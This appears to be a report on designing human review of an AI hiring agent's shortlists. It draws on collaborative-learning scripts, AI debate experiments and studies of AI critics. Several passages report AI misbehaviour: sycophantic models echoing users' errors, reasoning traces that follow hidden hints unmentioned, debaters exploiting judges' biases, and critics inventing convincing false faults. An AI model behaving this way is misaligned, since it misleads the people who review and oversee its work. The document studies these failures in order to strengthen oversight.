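Finally, the groups in the experiment built a ranking from scratch rather than reviewing one, and the AI argued against suggestions that people had just made. A critic of the recruiter's shortlist would argue against a finished list that the recruiter hadn't made and might be glad to approve.

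The experiment is a good reason to test an AI critic that knows things the reviewer doesn't, but a much weaker reason to tell a colleague who knows no more than the reviewer to object.

### Critics among colleagues

CSCL researchers have more experience with roles for people. In studies in the 2000s, Tammy Schellens, Bram De Wever and colleagues at Ghent University gave students in online discussion groups roles such as moderator, theoretician, summariser and source searcher. Summarisers tended to write more advanced contributions, which tested and combined ideas, while source searchers tended to write less advanced ones.

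That ranking might be the wrong way round for review. A source searcher brings in material instead of weighing arguments, so the role scores low under a coding scheme for discussion. But someone has to open the folder to find the nine scans, and a summariser who works only from the trace won't find them. A company should choose roles based on the errors it is worried about, and a reviewer told only to be a "critic" may not know to look for a missing file.

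Roles can stay with one person or rotate. In the Munich experiment with conflicting roles, each student analysed one case and criticised the other two members' analyses, so everyone practised both, which suits training. A fixed critic gets more practice at finding faults, but colleagues may leave the checking to her and may stop listening if she objects every time. It is not known whether a fixed or a rotating critic catches more errors in AI work. Rotating the role every week or two seems a sensible compromise, since changing critics with every shortlist gives them too little time to learn where the agent tends to fail.

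Reviewers who are given different evidence don't need to pretend to disagree. For example, if one recruiter counts 80 applications and another counts 71 candidates mentioned in the trace, they disagree because they have seen different things. This fits the hint from Radkowitsch and colleagues that criticism works better once people have shared what they know. The recruiters still have to compare their numbers, so the script should require them to write both down.

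The main objection to devil's advocates is that people can tell when disagreement is an act. In two studies published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who sincerely held a minority view. Sincere dissent led to more ideas and more original ones, while the devil's advocate prompted people to think of further arguments for what they already believed. If reviewers react the same way, assigning someone to object to every shortlist could leave the recruiter more confident in a bad one.

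This is a serious objection, and it may also bear on the survival experiment, where the contrarian's dissent presumably looked sincere to most members. But Nemeth and colleagues studied how much people thought and how original their thoughts were, not whether they found a factual error. A critic's sincerity hardly matters when the criticism is that nine files are missing.

A company can't order sincere dissent, but it can make it more likely. If two recruiters each choose five candidates before opening the agent's list, the one whose choices differ more from it can be the critic. Scheuer and colleagues similarly paired students who had reached opposite conclusions. The company can also change the task from "argue that this list is wrong" to "find the most likely fault and say whether it is real", so that a critic who finds no real fault doesn't have to pretend there is one.

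### Two AIs and a human judge

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, hoping a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Early experiments gave mixed results, and the clearest successes came when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Three later experiments tested people without a hidden text.

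Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, before and after a discussion with GPT-4o. In a debate, two copies of the model argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the participant could question both. In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single copy argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, which was wrong about half the time.

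*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used debates about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic passenger flight. Each human judge read one short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

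In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. All participants could question an AI model that they knew was usually right. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

| Experiment | Both sides argued | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% correct before, 70.1% after | Single adviser: 61.4% before, 60.0% after |
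| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% before, 57.6% after | Single adviser: 51.3% before, 48.8% after |
| Recchia and colleagues | 73% after | No prepared arguments: 69% after |

The first two experiments favour debate, though the second is less clear than it looks. Its debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the gain could be a return towards that level. Each condition had only about 80 to 90 people, so by a simple calculation the gap between the final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, could also be random variation.

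A bigger problem for a company is that these two experiments compared debate with a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer about half the time. That would be a very poor record for a commercial product, and debate would have a smaller advantage over an adviser that is usually right.

Recchia and colleagues used a more realistic mix, in which the model's own answer was right for three of the four questions. Reading both sides made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Accepting the model's answer every time would have given a score of 75%, slightly higher than either group's. But people who had read both sides deferred to the model less and were more accurate when it was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that last comparison in advance, but it covers the cases for which a company employs a reviewer.

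Reading both sides also made people's confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right, whereas Rahman and colleagues found that confidence was a better guide after debate than after consultancy. The findings may again differ because the studies used different comparisons, since an adviser that is wrong half the time leaves many people confidently wrong.

Debate therefore seems most useful where the AI is often wrong or where missing an error would have serious consequences. For routine shortlists from a reliable agent, it may lower overreliance without raising the share of correct decisions. It also takes time, about eleven minutes per session in the COVID-19 experiment.

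A company with several judges should probably let them decide separately. Carro and colleagues combined the judgments of people who had read a debate. A majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8%. When judges instead discussed the debate for three to ten minutes, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. A neutral coordinator led these discussions, so they don't show what a designated critic would have added.

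A reviewer's confidence could help decide which cases need a second look. Judges who had read a debate on the question they were answering were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 74.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. A recruiter who is still unsure after a debate could pass the shortlist to a colleague.

Assigning someone to disagree does not guarantee that the truthful side wins. In 121 of 196 cases in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges sided with the debater who exploited a cognitive bias.

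### When the critic is wrong

An AI critic without an opponent needs fewer resources than a debate and is easier to add to a review screen. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) proposes such a devil's advocate to challenge the explanations that accompany AI predictions, and cites an earlier experiment in which groups found one useful. However, people may make worse decisions with a critic even if they find it useful.

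The single-adviser sessions in the COVID-19 experiment show how this can happen. The table groups them by whether the judge started with the right answer and by which answer the adviser defended.

| Judge's first answer | Adviser argues for | Judges right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 89.6% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 74.7% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 18.9% |

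The two middle rows describe a critic that opposes whatever the judge believes. It corrected about three quarters of the judges who were wrong, but it also persuaded half of those who were right to change their answer.

Whether such a critic helps depends on how often the reviewer is right to begin with. If that share is *r*, a critic that always objects improves accuracy only when

(1 − *r*) × 0.747 > *r* × 0.507

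which means *r* must be below about 0.60. Suppose instead that a recruiter's first judgment is right for 95 of 100 shortlists. At the same rates, the critic would correct about 4 decisions and spoil about 48.

Losses should be smaller in practice because the recruiter has the agent's trace, which gives reasons for the shortlist, and can check claims against the applications. Judges in the experiment faced a persistent adviser with no one arguing the other side. When a second AI argued against the adviser, judges with mainstream views who began with the right answer abandoned it only about 13% of the time, compared with 36% with a single adviser. This is the best argument for giving the critic an opponent, or at least letting the first agent reply once.

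A critic can also invent faults. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which used AI judges instead of human ones, describes critics that worked through a correct program step by step, made a mistake, and then explained convincingly why the program was wrong. A reviewer who can't read code would have little defence against that. The same critics almost never invented objections when the task was abstract puzzles, so a company needs to test a critic on the company's own tasks.

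Results from a working review system suggest that people don't accept criticism blindly. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), AI models flagged possible faults in AI-generated video adverts, and five reviewers accepted or rejected the flags. They rejected 153 of 187 flags about pronunciation but accepted 75% of those about the product's appearance. When people labelled a set of adverts without seeing any flags, only 46% of the AI's product flags were right by those labels.

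The paper points out that overreliance isn't the only possible explanation for that gap. The AI had flagged 70% of scenes in the reviewed adverts and 47% in the labelled set, so the reviewed adverts probably contained more real faults. To test for overreliance, a company would have to plant false flags among the real ones and count how many its reviewers accept. The same test would suit any AI critic, since planting errors only in the shortlists can't show how often the critic misleads people about good shortlists.

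The safest critic is probably one whose objections the reviewer can verify without trusting the critic. A reviewer can check "The folder has 80 files and the trace mentions 71 applicants" in a minute, whereas "The ranking undervalues leadership" starts an argument that the more fluent AI may win. The company can require the critic to support every objection with a file name, a line of the advert or a number, and to report when it finds no fault.

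A recruiter can also expose the agent's mistakes by questioning it. Recchia and colleagues looked at 72 conversations in which people answered correctly although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced the right answer together from several questions, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time, so some of the apparent skill was luck.

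### One AI for the team or one each

When several people review together, the company must decide whether they share one AI critic or each have their own. *How GenAI Mentor Configurations Shape Early Collaborative Dynamics* (Zha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements among 38 students in two eighth-grade classes in China. Groups of three or four planned a "smart garden" with an AI mentor. Each group in one class shared a mentor on one device, while each student in the other class had their own mentor.

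| Share of coded turns | Shared AI | One AI each | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing or applying ideas | 23.6% | 12.8% | 0.049 |
| Unrelated to the task | 35.7% | 61.4% | 0.043 |
| Addressed to the teacher | 0% | 3.9% | 0.005 |

Groups with a shared AI seem to have worked together more closely. Students with their own AI often had to reconcile different answers, and one admitted they just "typed and paste from AI". The methods section swaps the labels of the two conditions, but the introduction and results are consistent about which class was which.

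The evidence is thin. Each arrangement was tried in only one class, so any other difference between the classes could explain the results. Two of the three p-values are barely below 0.05, and the study compared the classes on dozens of codes. It measured only how students talked, not how good their plans were. The classes hardly differed in how often students judged the AI's output, which is the behaviour closest to review, with 18 such turns in the shared class and 25 in the other.

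Closer agreement among reviewers isn't necessarily good. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people rated a research paper based on the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but this is what we would expect if a shared critique anchors everyone on the same few issues. Four reviewers who agree for that reason provide little more protection against mistakes than one.

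Zha and colleagues suggest that classes might start with a shared AI and move to individual ones. A review team should probably do the reverse. Each recruiter would first question their own AI critic and record a verdict, and then the team would look at the differences together on one screen. The team would use conflicting answers, which were a nuisance in the classroom, to decide where to look.

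Copies of the same model may make the same mistake, especially if they all read only the trace. The team gains more by giving one critic the trace and another the folder of applications, because only the critic with the folder can detect that nine files won't open.

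## Write prompts that make the reviewer answer the model's reasoning

What reviewers write depends heavily on the question they are asked, whoever has the job of objecting. A review checklist might include the question "Have you reviewed the reasoning?" A recruiter who has read all three pages and one who has read none will both tick "yes", so the company can't use the answer to tell who read the reasoning.

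One example of a transactive prompt is "Which step would change the conclusion if it were false, and what did you check it against?" To answer it properly, the recruiter has to choose a step, work out what depends on it, and name a source outside the trace. A colleague can then check the answer against the same source.

The recruiter can still bluff, or leave the box empty, as the students in Munich often did. Experiments with students haven't established that transactive prompts teach more than other prompts. The better reason to use them in review is that they make careless answers easier to recognise.

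### The parts of an argument

In 1958, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published a scheme, still used by teachers, that divides an argument into parts, each of which a reviewer can ask about. Suppose the agent writes that a candidate speaks fluent German because she studied in Vienna for two years. The claim is that she speaks fluent German, and the ground is the fact that supports it, her two years of study in Vienna. The warrant is the general rule that connects the two, that people who study in Vienna for two years become fluent. A qualifier limits the claim, for instance with "probably" or "unless her course was in English".

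| Part | Question for the reviewer | What the answer might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What exactly would I be accepting? | The job requires written German, and the agent only mentions speaking |
| Ground | Where does the application say this? | The CV says one year, not two |
| Warrant | What general rule does this step rely on, and does it hold here? | Many courses in Vienna are in English |
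| Qualifier | When would the claim be wrong? | She may have forgotten her German since, so the interviewer should test it |

The boxes in the Munich experiments covered claims, grounds and qualifications but not warrants. The warrant question may be the most useful of the four for AI review. The agent's example doesn't state its warrant, and readers tend to supply a missing rule without noticing. A recruiter who checks the CV and finds Vienna there may think this confirms the whole step.

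The closest test of a warrant question, the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, doesn't settle whether it works.

### Two scripts with opposite results

In *Facilitating argumentative knowledge construction through a transactive discussion script in CSCL*, Noroozi, Weinberger and colleagues (2013) tested a script that prompted students to paraphrase their partner's written reasoning, criticise it, ask meaningful questions about it, construct counterarguments and propose a synthesis of the two positions. The 60 university students worked in pairs, with one student of water management and one of international development in each. They discussed how to encourage farmers to use water sustainably, applying the theory of community-based social marketing.

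The researchers randomly assigned pairs to work with or without the script. Pairs with the script argued better during the discussion and afterwards knew significantly more about both the subject and argument in general. The researchers tested the five prompts together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The pairs resemble the recruiter and the agent in one respect, since each partner knew things the other didn't. Vogel and colleagues cite a related experiment in which scripts for sharing knowledge and for discussing it both helped students learn.

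An earlier script had the opposite effect. In *Epistemic Cooperation Scripts in Online Learning Environments* (2005), Mäkitalo, Weinberger and colleagues divided 48 first-year students in Munich into 16 groups of three. The groups spent 80 minutes applying attribution theory to three cases, including the one about the boy who fails at mathematics. For half the groups, the window for each new analysis already contained headings and questions. These students had to list the facts that the theory could explain, decide whether the cause was internal or external and stable or variable, predict the consequences, and list the facts that the theory could not explain.

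Groups with this script wrote about 42% more, though the word count may include the prompts themselves. Afterwards, each student analysed a new case alone. Groups without the script averaged 10.75 correct links between the theory and the case, and groups with it averaged 5.00. The researchers looked for only six links per student, so these figures are presumably totals for three people. With eight groups per condition, the true difference could be anywhere from about one link to eleven. Weinberger and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which prompts about content had a similar effect, but some of the same students may have taken part in both experiments, so the two findings may not be independent.

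Mäkitalo and colleagues suspect that the script made students feel too certain of what to do. Students asked each other an average of 3.0 questions in groups with the script and 6.75 in groups without it, although this difference was only marginally significant. In one group without a script, a student asked, "Can you really label this as an internal stable attribution?" A partner explained why, and the first student built on the explanation. In a group with the script, a student objected that laziness is a variable cause because a person can stop being lazy, but the partner she disagreed with never replied. The researchers chose these two groups because they fitted the overall results, so the excerpts illustrate the explanation but don't test it.

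The researchers also admit that their prompts were rather closed questions. Vogel and colleagues think the result supports the view that scripts fail when they don't make students respond to each other. That is plausible, since students could fill in every heading without reading what their partners had written. But the two experiments also differed in subject, group size and much else, so the wording of the prompts may not explain the opposite results.

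A company can easily make the same mistake by having the recruiter fill in a form with each candidate's qualifications, years of experience and notice period. The completed form looks thorough, but the recruiter can copy every entry from the agent's text without questioning any of it.

### A trace with one unsupported step

Suppose the job advert requires three years' experience of managing staff, and the agent has put a candidate called Holt on the shortlist. The agent gives this reasoning, which is invented for the example:

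1. The advert requires at least three years' experience of managing staff.
2. Holt's CV says she was a project manager at a freight company from March 2021 to June 2025.
3. That is more than four years.
4. Holt managed a team throughout this period.
5. Holt therefore meets the requirement.

Holt's CV mentions budgets and delivery dates, but nobody who reported to her. Step 4 relies on the unstated warrant that project managers manage staff, but many only coordinate people who report to someone else. The other steps before the conclusion are correct.

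The table applies the checklist question, the five kinds of prompt from the script by Noroozi and colleagues, and two prompts about evidence.

| Prompt | Shallow answer | Sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| Have you reviewed the reasoning? | Yes. | Yes. |
| Put the reasoning in your own words. | Holt has over four years' experience, so she qualifies. | The agent infers from Holt's job title that she managed staff. |
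| Criticise the weakest step. | It could be more detailed. | Step 4, because the CV doesn't mention any staff. |
| Ask the agent a question that could change your decision. | Are you sure? | Which line of the CV shows that people reported to Holt? |
| Make the best case against the conclusion. | Other candidates may have more experience. | Holt may have coordinated people who reported to someone else. |
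| Which step would change the conclusion if it were false, and what did you check it against? | Step 3. I worked out the dates again and they are right. | Step 4. I read the whole CV and found nobody who reported to her. |
| For each step, copy the line that supports it. | Step 4: "project manager". | Step 4: no such line. |
| Weigh both sides and say what should happen next. | Approve. | Ask Holt how many people reported to her, then decide. |

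With almost any of these prompts, a recruiter who thinks hard will find the fault in the model's reasoning. Even paraphrasing the reasoning exposes the jump from a job title to a team, though the paraphrase prompt doesn't require the recruiter to object. The prompts differ more in how a recruiter in a hurry will answer them.

The prompt about which step would change the conclusion has a weakness here, because it lets the recruiter choose the step, and people may well choose one that is easy to confirm. The shallow answer is true, since Holt would fail the requirement if the dates were wrong, and the recruiter did check them. The answer therefore looks diligent even though it misses the fault.

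Asking for a supporting line for every step is the most reliable way to expose this fault. The recruiter can't skip step 4, and even a shallow answer puts the words "project manager" next to the claim about managing a team, so a colleague can see that the job title doesn't establish the claim. This would be tedious for a three-page trace, so a workable compromise is to have the recruiter list every step that the conclusion depends on and copy a line for each. Software could then check that the copied lines appear in the application.

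The fault in step 4 doesn't mean the conclusion is false. Holt may have managed ten people and forgotten to say so. A recruiter who rejects her because of the gap in the agent's reasoning would be making their own mistake, so the last prompt matters too.

### When the AI asks the question

An AI system can also put its explanation as a question. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 204 people, who judged whether statements on socially divisive topics were logically valid. The study compared no feedback, an explanation from an AI that was always right, and the same kind of information turned into a question. In Holt's case, an explanation might be "Step 4 is unsupported, because project managers don't always have staff." As a question, it would be "If Holt was a project manager, does it follow that people reported to her?"

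People recognised flawed statements significantly better with the questions than with the explanations or no feedback. MIT Media Lab's page about the same project, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, reports that they also became more interested in checking other sources.

However, the AI in this experiment was never wrong, and a question based on a mistake could mislead people just as an explanation could. The reported gain was also on flawed statements, so a company that tests such questions should count how often reviewers flag sound statements as flawed.

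A later test was less encouraging. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) gave 98 people 40 factual claims to judge as true or false. After answering, participants could request advice, which came in one of eight styles, and then revise their answer. They requested advice 77% of the time. The table compares the Socratic style, which asked probing questions, with the two most conventional styles.

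| Style of advice | Did accuracy improve? | Extra time per claim, compared with direct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement of the key fact | Yes (p < 0.001) | – |
| Step-by-step explanation | Yes, by 22 percentage points (p < 0.001) | 12 seconds |
| Socratic question | No (p = 0.57) | 18 seconds |

Each style came with its own five claims, so differences between the claims may explain some of the results, and Sabouri and colleagues call the study exploratory. Still, one example shows why the questions failed. For the claim that Phil Knight founded the shoe company ASICS, the advice was "How are Nike and ASICS connected?", which only helps people who already know that Knight co-founded Nike. Participants in the earlier experiment could find a logical flaw by thinking about the statement in front of them, but people can't work out a missing fact that way.

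This suggests putting the relevant fact into the review screen's question, as in "The CV lists budgets and delivery dates but no staff. What shows that Holt managed a team?" If the screen only asks "Did Holt manage staff?", the recruiter has to guess.

Participants' confidence rose with every style of advice, including those that didn't make them more accurate. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites experiments in which people reflected more on their own thinking when an AI system asked them questions than when it mainly gave answers. This reflection may be worthwhile in itself, but a company shouldn't treat reviewers' sense of having thought harder, or the extra time they spend, as evidence that they caught more errors.

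Experts can also find questions pointless. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) showed six spine specialists a tool that predicts how well back pain treatments will work and displays questions beside the predictions. One question was whether it mattered that the patient was 47, close to a threshold of 50. The specialists mostly thought that such questions wouldn't help them reflect, because they already considered these factors or thought them unimportant. But they saw some value in reminders at the end of a long day, and in questions for less experienced colleagues.

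The researchers concluded from the interviews that a good question fits the case, raises something the expert wouldn't routinely consider, has an answer the expert can act on, comes at the right moment and doesn't demand too much. Six people's opinions of a prototype are weak evidence, but whether the expert would routinely consider the point anyway is a useful test for any prompt. An experienced recruiter will read the job title without a reminder, but may need one to ask whether the title means what the agent took it to mean.

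If a language model writes the questions, someone has to check those too. When the same researchers had a model write questions, a few referred to measurements, such as haemoglobin levels, that weren't in the patient data. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a design guide that recommends the technique, also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises testing them with a system's actual users.

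### Training people to question the AI

A preliminary study from May 2026 suggests that training reviewers once, though simpler than changing the screen they use, may not be enough. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. They had 60 people with little experience of chatbots rank items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, first alone and then after a conversation with GPT-4o. Participants did this twice before training and twice after.

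The training consisted of two short videos. Everyone watched the first, which introduced AI literacy and warned about sycophancy. In the second, 28 people got five general tips for writing clear prompts. The other 32 got five tips against sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of a prompt, requesting criticism and asking for evidence.

Participants' final rankings did not improve significantly after either kind of training. For every four additional wrong items in a participant's own first ranking, GPT-4o recommended roughly one more wrong item. The tips against sycophancy did not reduce the share of people's errors that reappeared in the advice, but they did make the model less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the same position as the user had. The abstract describes this as better advice, although the items are still wrong in their new positions.

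The study had no group without training, so it can't rule out that both videos helped and that changes over time hid the benefit. It also trained people to write to an AI, which is a different skill from checking a trace. Still, it gives a company little reason to expect that a video can replace a well-placed prompt.

The study also bears on how recruiters word their questions to the agent. "Holt managed a team, didn't she?" shows the model which answer the recruiter expects, and the model may go along with it. "Are you sure?" hints at the opposite answer. "Which line of the CV shows how many people reported to Holt?" doesn't favor either answer, and the recruiter can check the reply against the CV.

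### What a trace can leave out

All the prompts about Holt treat the five steps as the reasons for the agent's decision, but the steps may not be the real reasons. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Suppose the folder of applications also contains a note from the manager reading "I liked Holt". The agent might include her because of the note and then write five steps about her experience. The recruiter could confirm every step without learning about the note.

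Language models do behave like this in experiments. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises studies in which researchers put a hint about the answer in the prompt, and models often followed it without mentioning it in their reasoning. Other work it cites calls some traces "performative" because the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. Traces tend to be more faithful when the model needs the written steps to solve the problem. A trace of a long calculation may therefore be better evidence than an explanation of why one candidate seems stronger than another.

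A trace can still influence a model's answer without working the way it appears to. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), researchers cut passages out of a model's reasoning about a board game, had it continue from the shortened text, and measured how often it chose a different move. They concluded that the reasoning does drive the choice. But the traces looked like a search through many possible sequences of moves, while the model's choices depended mostly on how good the immediate move looked.

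A company can't simply look up how faithful its own model's traces are. No leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure faithfulness in different ways, and Google DeepMind does not systematically include such tests in its safety framework reports. Outside researchers have tested 18 leading models, which suggests that a common standard is possible.

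Reviewers can't judge faithfulness by reading, either. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated several kinds of trace. They found the raw traces of the reasoning model R1 the most tiring and the least faithful. Summaries and explanations that a model had written afterwards seemed more faithful, evidently because a tidy account feels more honest. People also read the wrong story into reasoning texts, as the title of *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) puts it.

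A prompt should therefore ask the recruiter whether the written argument supports choosing Holt. It shouldn't ask why the agent chose Holt, since nobody can tell that from the trace. If the argument holds and its facts are correct, there is a good case for Holt, whatever happened inside the model. But the recruiter can't conclude that the agent treated all the applicants this way, or that the trace mentions everything that mattered.

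Some prompts must therefore send the reviewer to evidence outside the trace. Sources help with this, as Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found. People relied less on a model's incorrect answers when the answers came with sources, and also when the explanations contradicted themselves. The company could have the agent link every claim about a candidate to a page of the application, and then add prompts like these:

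- **Count.** How many files are in the folder, and how many applicants does the trace account for?
- **Compare.** Open the application of someone the agent rejected. Does the reason it gave for including Holt apply to this person too?
- **Change the input.** Remove the manager's note and run the agent again. Is Holt still on the list?

The last check takes too long to run on every shortlist, so someone would have to run it on a sample, and several times for each shortlist because agents can give different answers to the same input. The comparison takes a few minutes and might reveal that the agent accepted "project manager" as management experience for Holt but not for somebody else. The count would reveal the nine missing scans, which questions about Holt's five steps could not have revealed.

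## Decide how much to prescribe, and when to withdraw it

A company could ask its recruiters to choose five names before opening the agent's shortlist, count the files, copy a line of the CV for every step of the trace, write the best case against the list and answer a second AI's objections. Each step may be worth the time it takes, but all of them together would probably lead even a careful recruiter to fill in boxes as fast as possible. The company therefore has to decide how many steps to require, from whom and for how long.

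### The case against over-scripting

The standard warning against requiring too much is Pierre Dillenbourg's *Over-scripting CSCL* (2002). He agreed that scripts can help, but a designer can arrange phases in an orderly sequence that has nothing to do with collaborative learning. He asked whether "the fun and the richness of group interactions" would survive scripting, and answered that it depends on how the designer expects the script to produce useful interaction. Similarly, the designer of a review script should be able to name the error each step is meant to catch, and should remove any step for which nobody can name one.

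Wise and Schwarz (2017) reopened the dispute in *Visions of CSCL*. They consulted CSCL researchers and turned their views into eight dialogues between a provocateur, who attacks the field's habits, and a conciliator, who builds on its achievements. In one dialogue, the provocateur argues that learners' freedom to act should take priority over scripts. Radkowitsch and colleagues summarise the position as saying that overly specific instructions make people feel controlled and less willing to take part, and that any benefits are limited to collaboration skills. The usual reply is that students without support often collaborate badly. The dialogues are based on expert opinion rather than measurements, and Wise and Schwarz deliberately left the question open.

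Researchers still disagree about when a script stops supporting people and starts controlling them. In *Revisiting Wise & Schwarz’s Provocations for CSCL*, Malcolm, Borge and colleagues describe a 2026 symposium in which three contributors argue that scripts should structure interactions without dictating how students think. That aim is sensible, but it doesn't tell a designer when a script has gone too far. TEL Thesaurus' *Collaboration script* describes over-scripting as rigidity that may spoil the natural richness of collaboration, but that richness is hard to measure. *How to Realize Flexible Scripting in CSCL* notes that researchers have stressed the risk of over-scripting but paid little attention to defining it.

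The criticism includes several separate worries, each of which would look different in a review team. The signs in this table are inferences, and each could have a harmless explanation.

| Worry | Possible sign among reviewers | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The script takes attention away from the task | Reviews take longer, but reviewers catch no more errors | The shortlists have become harder |
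| People lose interest when they can't decide how to work | Reviewers leave optional boxes empty | The prompts don't fit the case |
| The script displaces good habits | An experienced recruiter stops raising problems that no prompt mentions | The agent has improved |
| People go through the steps without thinking | Reviewers copy answers from the trace, or fill in the boxes after deciding | Routine cases call for the same answers |
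| A fixed order doesn't suit unusual cases | Objections reach the manager by phone and never appear on the form | Phoning is quicker |

Time stamps can help with the fourth worry. If a recruiter reads for nine minutes and then fills in six boxes within twenty seconds, they probably made the decision before filling in the boxes.

How much a script prescribes depends partly on how hard the script is to avoid. EduTech Wiki lists five degrees of coercion, adapted from Dillenbourg's chapter. The recruiter's version in the last column is invented.

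| Degree | With students | With the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Induced | The interface suggests a way of working without stating it | The screen shows the number of files beside the number of applicants in the trace |
| Instructed | The teacher explains the rules | A guideline asks recruiters to compare the two numbers |
| Trained | Students practise the method first | Recruiters practise on old shortlists |
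| Prompted | Cues appear during the work | A question about the two numbers appears above the shortlist |
| Follow-me | Students can't continue until they comply | The "approve" button stays inactive until the recruiter enters both numbers |

According to the wiki, stronger coercion brings people's behaviour closer to the script but raises the risk of over-scripting. The weakest form is easy to prepare but often has little effect.

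However, a compulsory step can be short. Entering two numbers takes the recruiter a few seconds, while an optional form with twenty boxes can be a burden even for someone who skips half of them. A company will probably do better with one or two short compulsory steps than with a long list of optional ones, which people tend to skip.

### Whether scripts put people off

The worry about motivation rests on self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. It holds that people work willingly when they feel they are acting by choice, are good at what they do, and belong to the group. A script can reduce the sense of choice. But Radkowitsch and colleagues point out that it can also give people an early success, which makes them feel competent, and reduce free-riding, which discourages the members who do the work.

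When they pooled the few studies that measured motivation, the average effect of scripts was slightly positive (*g* = 0.13) but not statistically significant. One experiment they describe found a positive effect when students worked at different times, and a negative but non-significant effect when students worked at the same time. In another, students who used a script for peer review, the activity closest to the recruiter's, found the task and the collaboration more motivating than students without a script did, and were less motivated by grades.

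So the experiments don't support the claim that scripts generally put people off, but they don't rule out a modest loss of motivation. Most students use a script for far less time than a recruiter would, and people used the forced steps in the food experiment only briefly. A procedure that is interesting at first may become tiresome by the tenth week, so a company should wait a couple of months before surveying its reviewers about a script.

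### What detailed scripts achieved

Vogel and colleagues sorted scripts by the lowest level that their guidance reached. The most detailed scripts, which went down to single steps called scriptlets, had an average effect of 1.47 on collaboration skills, the largest of the three levels. This is evidence against the idea that detailed instructions are generally harmful.

Radkowitsch and colleagues counted how many of three types of activity each script prompted: sharing information, negotiating, and coordinating the work. By this measure, simpler scripts had larger average effects on collaboration skills (1.09 for one type, 0.67 for two and 0.52 for three), but the differences were not significant and shrank when the researchers left out the outliers.

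The two findings are compatible, because a script can guide a single activity in great detail, as the boxes for claims, grounds and qualifications did in Munich. Together, they suggest that a script should prompt few activities and guide each one closely. But the evidence is weak, because Vogel and colleagues had few comparisons for collaboration skills, including the two outliers, to divide among all the levels of detail, and some of the tests favoured people who had seen a script's labels.

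Even a firm average could hide harm to experienced people. Suppose that nine tenths of learners gain 0.3 standard deviations from a script and the other tenth lose 0.3. The average effect is then

0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.24

This happens to equal the average effect on domain knowledge that Radkowitsch and colleagues found, but the average would be the same if everyone gained 0.24. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to measure what people can already do and report results for beginners and experienced people separately. Vogel and colleagues recommend that future studies measure learners' existing collaboration skills. They also note that most of the variation between studies is not yet clearly explained, and differences in experience could account for some of it.

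### One shortlist, two reviewers

Fischer and colleagues define over-scripting more precisely than its critics do. In their theory, it happens when a collaboration script stops people from using a higher-level part of an internal script that they already have and could apply without help. A collaboration script should therefore address the highest level for which the person already has the lower-level parts.

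In the trace about Holt, for example, the agent infers from the title "project manager" that she managed staff. A new recruiter can read a CV but has never tested an AI system's argument against one. An experienced recruiter has done this many times and also knows how to look for missing applicants. The table applies the theory to both recruiters.

| Level of prompt | Example | New recruiter | Experienced recruiter |
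|---|---|---|---|
| Scriptlet (single steps) | For each step in the trace, copy the line of the CV that supports it | Learns how to test a claim | Has to spell out something she does anyway |
| Scene (one phase) | Look for claims that the CV doesn't support | May check the dates and stop | Knows how to do this, so the instruction adds little |
| Play (the whole activity) | Decide whether this list can go to the manager, and say what would change your mind | Doesn't know where to begin | Can plan the check herself |

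On this account, the new recruiter should start with the first prompt and move up to the second once she tests claims properly. The experienced recruiter should get the third. If she has to fill in a box for every step, she may never ask a question she would have asked on her own, such as why all five candidates come from the same two companies.

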